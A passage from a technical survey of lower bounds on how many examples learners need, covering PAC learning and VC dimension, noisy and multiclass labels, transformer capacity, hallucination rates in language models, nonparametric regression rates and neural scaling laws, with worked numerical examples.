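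Despite the exponential gap between them, the two bounds together show that a class of bandit problems with Gaussian noise is learnable in finite time exactly when N is finite for every Δ above zero. Hanneke and Yang (2023) had shown that no such criterion can exist for all noiseless bandits, because the standard axioms of set theory do not determine whether certain classes are learnable. Their construction depends on the absence of noise.

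Combining the two measures narrows the gap. Let T₀ be the number of rounds that the decision-estimation coefficient requires. If the class of models is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of two of its models, the true number of rounds is at least the larger of T₀ and log N and at most their product, up to logarithmic factors and under mild conditions. The upper bound is therefore at most the square of the lower bound. For linear bandits, T₀ is d/ε² and log N is d, so the upper bound, d²/ε², matches the true number of rounds, while the lower bound is still d/ε².

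For classes that are not convex, the upper bound uses the coefficient of the class enlarged to include all mixtures, which can be far higher than the original class's coefficient. Chen and colleagues point to a family of decision problems with hidden states in which this enlargement is unavoidable. For this family, no polynomial in T₀ and the logarithm of the number of decisions bounds the number of rounds. A matching lower bound for general classes would have to measure a difficulty that neither the coefficient nor the covering number captures.

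## How many examples a classifier needs

A classifier assigns each input to a category, and its error is the probability of a wrong label. Lower bounds for classifiers rest on two facts. If the data contain no information about a label, a learner can only guess it, and if one of two labels is slightly more common, a learner needs many examples to find out which.

### Accuracy, confidence and VC dimension

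Leslie Valiant proposed the standard framework, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in 1984. A learner receives n labeled examples. The inputs come independently from an unknown distribution, and the labels come from an unknown classifier in a known class. The learner must return a classifier whose error rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution and the true classifier are. In this section δ is the probability of failure, not the distance it stood for earlier.

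The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, the class of classifiers that answer "yes" inside some interval of a line and "no" outside it has VC dimension 2. Given two points, an interval can contain both, either one or neither, so all four labelings are possible. Given three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one.

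A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. With k inputs, the class of linear classifiers has VC dimension k + 1. If the laboratory uses a linear classifier on its 100 measurements to predict whether a sample comes from a sick patient, the VC dimension is 101.

### Guessing the labels of unseen points

The classic lower bound is due to Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1988), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*. If the VC dimension V is at least 2, ε is at most 1/8 and δ is at most 1/100, every learner needs at least

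n ≥ (V − 1)/(32ε)

examples. For the laboratory's linear classifier with ε = 0.01, that is 100/0.32, or 313 examples.

The proof constructs a distribution under which a small training sample misses most of the labels. It uses 101 points that linear classifiers can label in every possible way. One point has probability 1 − 8ε = 0.92, and the other 100 share the remaining 0.08 equally, so each of these rare points has probability 0.0008. Fair coin flips decide the labels of the rare points.

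1. Among 312 examples, about 25 are rare points, so the learner usually sees the labels of at most 25 of them.
2. Every labeling of the unseen points is equally likely given the data. The learner is therefore wrong on each unseen point with probability one half.
3. If at least 50 rare points are unseen, the learner mislabels at least 25 of them on average. Its average error rate is then at least 25 × 0.0008 = 0.02, or 2ε.
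4. The learner's error rate on the rare points can never exceed 8ε. An average of at least 2ε is then possible only if the error rate exceeds ε with probability at least 1/7.
5. The examples reveal more than half of the rare points with probability at most e^(−(V − 1)/12). This is 0.92 when V is 2 and 0.0002 when V is 101.

In the worst case, V = 2, the failure probability is at least 0.08/7, just above 1 percent, which explains the condition on δ. For the laboratory's classifier, the same steps give a failure probability of about 14 percent, so 313 examples are far too few for 99 percent confidence. Even a learner that knew this distribution and lacked only the labels would need roughly 2,500 examples.

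Ehrenfeucht and colleagues did not seriously try to optimise the constant. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved it by a factor of 8/3, which raises the bound for the laboratory to 834. A much simpler argument uses a single rare point, which the learner has probability about (1 − ε)ⁿ of never seeing. It gives a bound of ((1 − ε)/ε) × log(1/δ), or 456, which exceeds the original 313 even though it does not depend on the VC dimension.

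*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves the same rate with an argument like Fano's, by bounding the mutual information between the hidden labels and the examples. Suppose the 100 rare points share a probability of 4ε and their labels are set by coin flips. An example reveals at most one bit about the labels if it is a rare point and nothing otherwise, so n examples carry at most 4εn bits. A learner with error at most ε has at least three quarters of the rare labels right, which takes at least 100 × (1 − h(1/4)), or about 19 bits, where h is the binary entropy. After a small correction for the 1 percent chance of failure, the laboratory needs at least 465 examples.

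Any learner that returns a classifier from the class consistent with all its examples needs at most on the order of (V log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples. For some classes, a learner that chooses its consistent classifier badly does need the extra factor of log(1/ε). Ehrenfeucht and colleagues asked whether a better learner could always avoid it, and *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) showed that one could, by giving a learner that matches the lower bound up to constants.

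### Noisy labels

So far, observing a point once has been enough to determine its label. With noisy labels, even the best classifier in the class makes mistakes, so ε now bounds the excess risk relative to that classifier.

Assouad's method gives the lower bound, using one yes-or-no test for each of d points, where d is the VC dimension. The class can label these points in every possible way, and each point has probability 1/d. At each point, a fair coin decides which label has probability (1 + γ)/2 and which has (1 − γ)/2.

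1. Choosing the less common label at one point adds γ/d to the excess risk.
2. Each point receives n/d examples on average.
3. One example has a KL divergence of about 2γ² between the two possibilities. By Pinsker's inequality, the learner picks the wrong label at a given point with probability at least ½(1 − γ√(n/d)). The number of examples at a point varies by chance, but because the square root is concave, this only strengthens the bound.
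4. Adding up the d points gives an excess risk of at least (γ/2)(1 − γ√(n/d)).
5. With γ = ½√(d/n), this is ⅛√(d/n).

An excess risk of ε therefore requires at least d/(64ε²) examples. For the laboratory's classifier and ε = 0.01, that is about 15,800. With noise, halving ε takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many.

Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, replaced Pinsker's inequality with the exact error of the best test, which takes a majority vote among the labels at each point. This raises the constant from 1/8 to 0.16997 in the limit of large n/d, and no larger constant holds for every class of VC dimension d. The laboratory's requirement rises to about 29,000 examples.

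They also checked the published constants. One textbook claimed a lower bound of 8d/ε², but its proof gives only d/(512ε²), which is 4,096 times smaller. The best correct bound at a stated confidence was d/(320ε²), for a failure probability of 1/64. They improved the constant from 320 to 41.3. The table compares the published bounds for a VC dimension of 101 and ε = 0.01.

| Labels | Bound | Probability of failure | Examples needed, at least |
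|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Ehrenfeucht and colleagues | 1% | 313 |
| No noise | One rare point | 1% | 456 |
| No noise | Mutual information | 1% | 465 |
| No noise | Devroye and Lugosi | 1% | 834 |
| Noisy | Earlier constant, 320 | 1.6% | 3,157 |
| Noisy | Kontorovich and Pinelis | 1.6% | 24,456 |

The effect of noise depends on r, the error rate of the best classifier in the class. The best possible excess risk is of order √(rd/n) + d/n, so reaching excess risk ε takes on the order of rd/ε² + d/ε examples. If ε is 0.01 and the best classifier is wrong on 30 percent of inputs, the first term, which comes from noise, is 30 times the second. If it is wrong on 0.1 percent, the first term is a tenth of the second, and learning takes about as many examples as it would with perfect labels.

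### More than two labels

With three or more labels, no single dimension determines both terms. The Natarajan dimension is the largest number of points for which one can choose two labels per point so that the class contains every combination of the chosen labels. The DS dimension, named after Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, uses a weaker condition. The class need only contain a finite set of labelings of the points where, for each labeling and each point, another labeling in the set differs at that point alone.

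With three labels, the labelings (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) and (3,1) of two points form a class with DS dimension 2, because either label in each of them can be changed alone to give another labeling in the class. The Natarajan dimension is 1, because the class doesn't contain all four combinations for any choice of two labels per point.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, prove a lower bound that involves both dimensions. For any target values N and D, they construct a class with Natarajan dimension N or N + 1 and DS dimension N + D. On some distribution, every learner then has an expected excess risk of at least

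(1/12)√(rN/n) + (1/15)(D/n)

when r is at least N/n and n is at least 4D. The same distribution forces both terms. They also give a learner that attains this rate up to logarithmic factors. The main theorems have proofs in Lean 4, a proof assistant that verifies every logical step by computer.

Noisy two-way tests produce the first term, as in the binary case. The second comes from unseen points, but the labels are no longer independent coin flips, so the proof must show that they are still hard to guess. It groups the labelings that agree with all the labels seen so far, putting two in the same group if they differ only at one particular unseen point. By the definition of the DS dimension, every group has at least two labelings, each with a different label at that point. So no label occurs there in more than half of the remaining labelings, and any guess is wrong at least half the time.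 In the example above, seeing label 1 at the first point leaves labels 1 and 2 equally likely at the second.

Suppose N is 10, D is 1,000, r is 1 percent and n is 100,000. The noise term is 0.00008 and the unseen-point term is 0.00067, eight times as large, even though the Natarajan dimension is small. Such classes need an enormous number of labels, one that grows exponentially with D/N. With few labels, the two dimensions differ by at most a logarithmic factor.

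### Transformers

Current language models are transformers, networks whose attention layers let each position in a sequence use information from earlier positions. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) determines how large a transformer's VC dimension can be. For L layers, W weights and an input of T positions, it is at most of order LW log(TW), and some architecture reaches order LW log(TW/L). Without noise, the number of examples needed in the worst case is this dimension divided by ε, up to a logarithmic factor. A longer input adds little to the dimension, since going from a thousand positions to a million only doubles log T.

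We prove the upper bound by counting the labelings the weights can produce. Once we fix which position each attention head selects and which hidden units are active, the output is a polynomial in the weights. A classical theorem limits the number of sign patterns a set of polynomials can have. Each attention head compares on the order of T³ pairs of scores, and taking the logarithm turns T³ into 3 log T.

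The lower bound comes from constructing a transformer that uses its input as a lookup table. Suppose T is 1,025 and L is 12.

1. The first 1,024 positions represent the numbers 0 to 1,023. Written in binary, these are all the possible strings of ten yes-or-no labels.
2. To give ten points any desired labels, the network only needs the address of the position whose digits match them.
3. One weight stores twelve such addresses, one for each layer, as the digits of a single number in base 2,050.
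4. At each layer, attention selects the position closest to the current number and reads one digit of its binary string. The network then subtracts the address and multiplies by 2,050, which brings up the next address.
5. The input specifies which layer's reading becomes the output.

One weight thus determines 12 × 10 = 120 labels, and a constant fraction of the W weights can do the same. This gives the LW log T part of the bound, and the rest comes from an older result for ordinary networks.

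The construction depends on weights of unlimited precision. Storing twelve digits in base 2,050 takes about 132 bits. A network with 16-bit weights and a fixed architecture can compute at most 2^(16W) different functions, so its VC dimension is at most 16W, regardless of its depth or input length. The theorem also assumes hard attention, in which each position reads only from the positions with the highest score. Real transformers use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. The best upper bound Yang and colleagues know for softmax attention with unrestricted weights grows polynomially with T instead of logarithmically.

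The result also extends to learning from chains of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Each training example contains an input and all T′ tokens that the true transformer generates from it, but the learner's score depends only on the last token. The obvious learner picks any transformer that reproduces every token of every chain, which corresponds to the standard training method called teacher forcing. It needs on the order of LW log((T + T′)W)/ε examples, up to a factor of log(1/ε) and a term for the confidence. In the worst case, any learner that uses the chains needs at least on the order of LW log((T + T′)W/L)/ε examples.

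That worst case is a set of transformers that all write the same chain for a given input and differ only in the final answer. The chain contains a table like the one above, where the transformer looks up its answer at the last step. The chains therefore give no information about the answers to unseen inputs, and the argument from 1988 applies almost unchanged. The worst-case bound does not rule out easier learning for particular classes whose chains do give information about the underlying rule.

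Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study transformers with softmax attention, finite-precision arithmetic and no positional encoding. In this setting, a learner that fits the training data exactly needs a number of examples proportional to the number of weights. If the learner instead draws random weights until they fit the data, and a small transformer can represent the true function, the number of examples needed grows more slowly with network size.

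They also ask when the learned function remains correct on sequences longer than those in training. Two such transformers that agree on all sequences up to some length C agree on every sequence. For random sequences over a two-letter alphabet, the number of examples in their guarantee is inversely proportional to the probability that K fair coin flips include at least C heads, where K is the maximum training length. If C is 15, that probability is 1 in 32,768 when K is 15 and 57 percent when K is 30, so doubling the maximum length cuts the number of examples in the guarantee by a factor of about 19,000. For some functions and input distributions, a lower bound on the error depends on the maximum training length and the number of examples in the same way.

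### Facts that appear once in the training text

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, such as a wrong birthday for a little-known person. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound on how often this happens by reducing the problem to classification. Let 𝓔 be the set of plausible errors and |𝓔| its size. The task is to distinguish valid statements drawn from the training distribution from errors drawn uniformly from 𝓔, with equal numbers of each. A language model assigns every statement a probability, so it can serve as a classifier that labels a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|𝓔|.

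1. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts some errors. Each has a probability above 1/|𝓔| in the model, so the fraction of errors it accepts is at most the probability that the model generates one of them.
2. Suppose it wrongly rejects some valid statements. Their total probability in the training distribution is the probability of falling below the threshold. In the model, that probability may differ by an amount called the calibration gap.
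3. In the model, the statements below the threshold are either errors or valid. The valid ones have total probability at most |𝓥|/|𝓔|, because each has at most 1/|𝓔|.

Adding the two kinds of mistake gives

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (classification error) − |𝓥|/|𝓔| − calibration gap

The classification error must be large if the facts have no pattern. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that the training text sometimes answers "I don't know". If a person's birthday never appears in the text, the learner can only guess it, as with the rare points of 1988. To estimate how often a new question concerns such a fact, they use Alan Turing's idea that the next item is new with probability roughly equal to the fraction of items seen exactly once so far. This fraction, not counting "I don't know" answers,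 is the singleton rate.

For N training examples, they prove that with probability at least 99 percent

rate of generated errors ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − calibration gap

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. Suppose 20 percent of the training examples are singletons and the calibration gap is zero. With a hundred million examples, the model's error rate is at least 18 percent. With a million it is at least 7.7 percent, and with ten thousand the correction for N is about 0.9, so the bound is empty. The rate itself is right, because an efficient algorithm with no calibration gap has an error rate of at most about the singleton rate.

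The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), whose model had no questions and no "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the general form of that earlier bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough, unless there is an added assumption about how probability is spread over the facts. The bound also assumes that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. *Innovation* distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes err from the stronger claim about how often it errs. The 2025 theorem gives a rate, but only for purely random facts. Many real facts are partly predictable from others, and a learner that uses those regularities can do better than the singleton rate.

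The theorem's most important limitation is that it gives a useful lower bound on the error rate only when the calibration gap is small. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never errs, which is consistent with the theorem because the program has a large calibration gap. Kalai and colleagues argue that the gap should be small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because otherwise multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor and rescaling would reduce the training loss. This argument does not apply to the later training that turns the model into an assistant, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for a finished chatbot. In OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

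For finished models, the authors offer a different explanation, based on incentives. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 percent confident.

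The remaining assumptions are that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can appear in only one wording, and that new questions come from the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect violations of these assumptions to raise the error rate. A search engine can lower it, since the model may be able to look up the missing fact. Their argument about grading still applies whenever the search finds nothing.

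## Learning smooth functions: rates, dimension and neural networks

Suppose the laboratory wants to predict the severity of a disease from a patient's 100 measurements. If severity is a weighted sum of the measurements plus noise, a good learner's excess squared error after seeing n patients is proportional to 1/n, so doubling the number of patients halves it. If the laboratory assumes only that severity changes smoothly with the measurements, halving the error eventually takes 67 million times as many patients. The proof uses Assouad's method, with one yes-or-no question for each small region of the input space.

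### The bump construction

Each example consists of an input x, uniform on a d-dimensional cube of side 1, and an outcome equal to f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The unknown function f is β-smooth. For β = 1, f changes by at most L per unit of distance. For β = 2, the slope of f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and larger values of β restrict higher derivatives in the same way. The loss is the squared difference between f and the estimate, averaged over the inputs.

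1. Divide the cube into cells of side h. There are h^(−d) of them.
2. Choose a smooth bump K that is zero outside a unit cube and satisfies the smoothness condition with L = 1. Put a copy in each cell, shrunk to width h and multiplied by Lh^β. The height has to shrink because squeezing a function by a factor h multiplies its second derivatives by 1/h².
3. Flip a fair coin for each cell to decide whether its bump is on or off. The bumps don't overlap, so every combination is still β-smooth.
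4. Two functions that differ in one cell have a squared distance of κL²h^(2β+d), where κ is the integral of K². The factor h^(2β) comes from the height of the bump and h^d from the share of inputs that land in the cell.
5. The KL divergence between them for n examples is nκL²h^(2β+d)/(2σ²). Choose h so that this equals 1/2. By Pinsker's inequality, every learner is then wrong about each cell with probability at least 1/4.
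6. A wrong answer for one cell costs at least a quarter of the squared distance in step 4. Adding up the h^(−d) cells gives

minimax risk ≥ κL²h^(2β)/16

The choice in step 5 makes h proportional to n^(−1/(2β+d)), so the bound is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

A simple method achieves this rate. To estimate f at a point, it fits a polynomial to the examples within a distance of about h. The squared error from approximating f by a polynomial is of order h^(2β), and the squared error from noise is of order σ²/(nh^d), because about nh^d examples lie within that distance. These two errors are equal at the same h as in the lower bound.

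Fano's method gives the same rate if one keeps only combinations of bumps that differ from one another in many cells. *Black-Box Assisted Regression* (2026) proves its lower bound this way.

If the loss is the error at one fixed point, a single bump over that point is enough for the lower bound. The learner must tell whether the bump is there, and a wrong answer gives a squared error equal to the bump's squared height, which is of order h^(2β). *Pointwise Adaptive M-estimation in Nonparametric Regression* (2011) credits this lower bound to Tsybakov and gives a local estimator that attains it. For the average error over the cube, a single bump gives a bound of only order σ²/n in any dimension.

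### What each extra dimension costs

The table gives the exponent 2β/(2β+d) for β = 2.

| Inputs d | Exponent | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.4 times as much |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.29 | 11 times |
| 100 | 0.038 | 67 million times |

The last row follows from counting cells. Halving h cuts the squared error by a factor of 2⁴ = 16. It also produces 2¹⁰⁰ times as many cells, and each needs 16 times as many examples, so the total number of examples grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁴. Halving the squared error once multiplies the number of examples by the fourth root of that, 2²⁶, or about 67 million. For f to be as easy to learn with 100 inputs as with one input and β = 2, it would need to be smooth to order 200.

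No method, including a neural network of any size, can beat this rate unless the function has structure beyond smoothness.

The exponent applies only to very large datasets, though. The grid needs at least two cells along each axis, which in 100 dimensions requires more than 10³¹ examples, even when κL² is as large as σ². With fewer examples, the construction still shows that the risk is at least κL²/256, but κ is below four billionths. This is because a bump with β = 2 can be no higher than half the squared distance to the nearest face of its cell, and in 100 dimensions nearly every point is close to a face. *The sample complexity of level set approximation* (2020), which uses bumps to bound the number of function values needed to locate a contour, also notes that its constant shrinks quickly with dimension.

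### Structure that lowers the exponent

**Low-dimensional inputs.** If all 100 measurements reflect five underlying quantities, the inputs lie on a five-dimensional surface. A grid on the surface needs only about h^(−5) cells, so the exponent for β = 2 rises to 4/9, and halving the error takes 4.8 times as much data. *Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions* (2025) proves a lower bound of this kind for estimating the whole distribution of an outcome given the inputs. The exponent in that bound depends on the dimension of the surface containing the inputs and on the outcome's full number of coordinates.

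**Sparsity.** If f depends on only s of the inputs, the learner must find them and then estimate a function of s variables. The lower bound in *Fitting sparse high-dimensional varying-coefficient models with Bayesian regression tree ensembles* (2025) has a term for each task. Finding d₀ relevant variables among p contributes d₀ log(p/d₀)/n, as in sparse linear regression, and estimating the function contributes n^(−2β/(2β+s)). The first term falls like 1/n, so the second is larger for large datasets.

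If f is a sum of 100 functions of one variable each, their errors add up, but the exponent of n is the same as for a single such function. *Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs* (2026) uses Assouad's method to prove a lower bound of order d × n^(−2γ/(2γ+1)) when the inputs have a rough density, where d is the dimension and γ is a smoothness exponent.

**Composition.** Suppose a tree of 99 two-input functions combines the 100 measurements in pairs, then keeps combining the results until one number remains. If every function in the tree has β = 2, the rate is n^(−2/3), so halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data. No learner can achieve a faster rate, because the class includes functions that depend on only two of the measurements. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that suitably sparse deep networks attain such rates up to logarithmic factors.

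*Black-Box Assisted Regression* assumes that the learner already has a predictor whose squared distance from f is at most δ². The learner only has to learn the difference, so the proof builds its bumps from functions of that size. Returning the predictor unchanged gives an error of at most δ², so in the worst case new data help only once n^(−2β/(2β+d)) falls below δ². With d = 100, β = 2 and δ² = 0.1, this takes about 10²⁶ examples, ignoring constants.

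### Flat minima of neural networks

For neural networks, the class of functions can depend on how training works. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose output is zero until a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold and then rises linearly. Gradient descent with step size η can settle stably only at a minimum whose largest curvature is at most 2/η, so large steps favour flat minima.

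Flatness limits a weighted sum of the units' sizes. When the inputs are uniform on a ball, a unit active only within a depth s of the surface has a weight of order s^(d+2) in this sum. When s is small, such a unit can be tall while adding almost nothing to the sum, which makes it useful as a bump.

1. The region where the unit is active is a cap with a share of the ball's volume of order s^((d+1)/2).
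2. About s^(−(d−1)/2) such caps fit around the surface without overlapping.
3. The data cannot reliably show whether a cap's unit is present if n × s^((d+1)/2) is of order 1, which means that s is of order n^(−2/(d+1)).
4. Together, the caps cover a share of the ball of order s. Since the units have a fixed height, the squared error of every learner is at least of order n^(−2/(d+1)).

Classical bumps become lower as they become narrower, whereas these keep their full height.

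Liang and colleagues also prove that stable minima whose error on each training example is no larger than the true function's have error at most of order n^(−(d+3)/(2d²+6d+3)) at the training inputs, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 5, the exponent is 0.33 in the lower bound and 0.10 in this upper bound, so a wide gap remains. In their experiments, with 32 to 512 noisy examples of a linear function, the measured exponent fell to about 0.1 at d = 5. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, it stayed above 0.5. The runs with weight decay also used a smaller step size (0.01 instead of 0.2), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

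Theory supports the contrast. For networks with small weights, the gap between training and test error shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/4) in any dimension. The lower bound still applies to weight decay, which works well if small weights can represent the true function but must fail, like any other method, on the tall, narrow units of the construction. The results cover only networks with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly over a ball.

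### Transformers that recall and regress

Kawata and Suzuki (2026), in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, study a transformer whose input is a mixture of documents, together with a query that points to one of them. The model must find that document and predict a number that depends on the document's distribution of tokens, such as a sentiment score. Because the input is a probability distribution, it has infinitely many coordinates, and applying the bump rate directly would give an exponent of zero.

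Kawata and Suzuki avoid this by assuming very smooth distributions. The j-th coordinate matters less by a factor of order e^(−cj^α), so a learner that wants accuracy ε can ignore all but about (log 1/ε)^(1/α) coordinates. Learning a function of D coordinates to accuracy ε takes roughly ε^(−D) examples, up to constants in the exponent. Substituting for D and solving for ε gives an error of

exp(−c(log n)^(α/(α+1)))

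This rate falls more slowly than any power of n but faster than any power of log n. With α = 1 and c = 1, halving the error from its level at a million examples takes about 280 times as much data, and halving it from its level at a trillion takes about 2,400 times as much.

The lower bound has the same power of log n as the upper bound, but the constant c may differ, and because c is in the exponent, the two bounds can be far apart. The lower bound is for distributions with random, independent coefficients, while the upper bound holds for any sufficiently smooth probability distribution. Both require that the documents point in clearly different directions, that there are no more documents than dimensions available to distinguish them, and that the answer changes gradually with the distribution.

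Rates can be even slower for learning functions of sets and graphs. *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization* (2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds for this problem that are powers of log n when the finer components of the target shrink polynomially. If the error is proportional to 1/log n, halving it requires squaring the number of examples n, say from a million to a trillion.

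In-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, allows faster rates when the inputs have a simple geometry. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, let the inputs lie on a mixture of curved surfaces. Surface k has dimension d_k, smoothness β_k and a share π_k of the n examples in the prompt. The minimax rate is

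sum over k of π_k × (nπ_k)^(−2β_k/(2β_k+d_k))

The lower bound comes from placing bumps on all the surfaces at once, with a separate scale for each surface, and applying Assouad's method. Suppose 90 percent of a 1,000-example prompt lies on a curve and the rest on a six-dimensional surface, with β = 2 on both. Ignoring constants, the error is 0.004 on the curve and 0.16 on the six-dimensional surface. The weighted average is 0.020, and four fifths of it comes from the six-dimensional surface.

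The surfaces must be well separated and not too sharply curved, and each must have enough examples. The estimator that attains the rate must also be given the dimension and smoothness of the relevant surface. Seo and Kim construct a transformer that imitates this estimator, and show that training on enough tasks gives the same rate on new ones.

The transformer's size is polynomial in n, but the exponent is very large. The construction stores a grid of candidate surface shapes, and for 100-coordinate inputs on five-dimensional surfaces with β = 2, the bound on the grid's size is n to the power 505,575. This proves that a suitable transformer exists, but we can conclude little from it about transformers of a practical size.

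### What this has to do with scaling laws

When developers train language models on more text, the test loss approaches a floor roughly as a power of the number of tokens. The exponent of this scaling law resembles the minimax exponent 2β/(2β+d), but it does not determine the dimension d. An exponent of 0.28 gives d/β ≈ 5.1, which could mean about ten dimensions with β = 2 or five with β = 1. The minimax exponent also describes the hardest problem in a class, and the measured one comes from training one kind of model on one body of text, which may be a much easier problem.

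*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-step argument to predict the exponent from the text itself.

1. The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance k between them, roughly as k^(−b). With n training tokens, sampling noise in a measured correlation is of order 1/√n. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance of about n^(1/(2b)).
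2. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous k tokens, approaches its limit roughly as k^(−g).
3. If a model makes good use of all the context within the detectable distance, the remaining loss comes from the context beyond it. The excess loss is then of order n^(−g/(2b)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, g is 0.325 and b is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much text would extend the usable context 3.7-fold and cut the excess loss by 35 percent. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on both and found agreement with the predictions within the error bars for most dataset sizes. The usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, far shorter than in current commercial models.

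The first step resembles a two-point argument because it determines when the data can distinguish a weak correlation from none. But it does not limit every learner, since pairwise correlations are not the only evidence about distant tokens. In simple artificial languages, convolutional networks learn faster than the formula predicts because they pool evidence from different positions. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore do not rule out larger exponents for other architectures.

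*Effective Frontiers* (2026) starts instead from the frequency of patterns. If the k-th most common pattern has probability proportional to k^(−α), a dataset of n examples covers roughly the first n^(1/α) patterns. The rest have total probability of order n^(−(α−1)/α), which is the predicted excess loss. An exponent of 0.28 would require α to be about 1.39. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on this total, but they would limit every learner only if the patterns were unrelated facts, like the birthdays in the last section.

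Yang (2025) makes a stronger claim in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*. For transformers whose weights barely move during training, the paper gives upper and lower bounds on excess risk that both fall as C^(−1/7), where C is the amount of computation. However, the published proof does not support this exponent as a limit on what is achievable.

The lower bound on the error from finite data compares two functions, zero and a small multiple of one fixed function. This gives σ²/(16n), the same as the two-point bound in the laboratory example, so it does not measure how hard transformers or language are to learn. The bound also does not depend on C. Yang's training recipe uses a number of parameters proportional to n³ and, up to logarithms, a training time proportional to n³, which makes C proportional to n⁷. The exponent 1/7 comes from rewriting 1/n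 in terms of C, and a recipe that used computation differently would give another exponent.

The proof of the matching upper bound also has a gap. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of balls needed to cover the class of networks. The proof bounds this number by a constant raised to the power of the number of parameters, but then treats the logarithm as a constant. The logarithm of that bound is proportional to the number of parameters, which is n³ in the recipe. With this correction, the bound on the error grows with n.

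Yang's own measured exponents also differ from the predicted ones. The theory implies that excess risk falls as 1/n, an exponent of 1 for data, but a fit to the Pythia language models gives 0.34. For computation, the measured exponents are 0.120 across models and 0.087 late in a single training run, against a predicted 0.143. Yang presents the experiments as testing only the theory's qualitative predictions, partly because the theorems concern squared error and language models minimise a different loss.

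*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) proves an upper bound that falls as the inverse square root of both data and model size, and describes it as consistent with the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020. Both are power laws, but the bound's exponent of 1/2 is larger than any of the measured values below.

| Exponent for data | Value | Data needed to halve the excess loss | Basis |
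|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, theory | 1 | 2 times as much | Two-point lower bound, flawed upper bound |
| *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* | 0.5 | 4 times | Upper bound only |
| Yang, Pythia models on WikiText | 0.34 | 8 times | Fit to measured losses |
| Chinchilla study (2022) | 0.28 | 12 times | Fit to measured losses |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | 0.185 | 42 times | Text statistics, checked against training |
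| Cagnetta and colleagues, WikiText | 0.141 | 136 times | Text statistics, checked against training |

The exponents in the two WikiText rows differ by more than a factor of two. A fitted exponent depends on how the models were trained and on the loss floor subtracted in the fit, so a theory that matches one measured value may not match another.

Matching upper and lower bounds have been proved for artificial problems. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) considers functions that depend on many hidden directions in the input, whose importance declines as a power law. It derives the smallest error that any estimator can achieve in recovering those directions, and shows that a two-layer network trained in two steps attains the optimal exponents. The lower bound determines the scaling law in this case because the class of functions is known exactly. Nobody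 has given a comparably exact description of the class to which natural language belongs.

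## What a learner must retain about its training data

So far, mutual information has measured how much the data reveal about an unknown truth. The mutual information between the training data and the learned model also limits how far the model's loss on its training examples can differ from its loss on new ones. A learner whose model carries little information about its training set therefore cannot overfit much. For some problems, however, every accurate learner must produce a model that carries a lot of this information.

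### Little information means little overfitting

Let S be a training set of n independent examples and W the model that a learner produces from it. The generalisation gap is the expected loss of W on a new example minus its average loss on S. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that the average gap is at most

√(2σ² I / n)

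where I is the mutual information between S and W. The number σ limits how widely the loss of a fixed model varies from one example to another. For a loss between a and b, it is (b − a)/2.

The proof compares real data with ghost data, as in the general form of Fano's method.

1. Evaluate W on an independent dataset of the same size. The average loss there equals the expected loss on a new example, and for any fixed model it fluctuates by about σ/√n.
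2. The KL divergence between the real pair (S, W) and the independent pair is I. A standard inequality for KL then gives t × gap ≤ I + t²σ²/(2n) for every t > 0.
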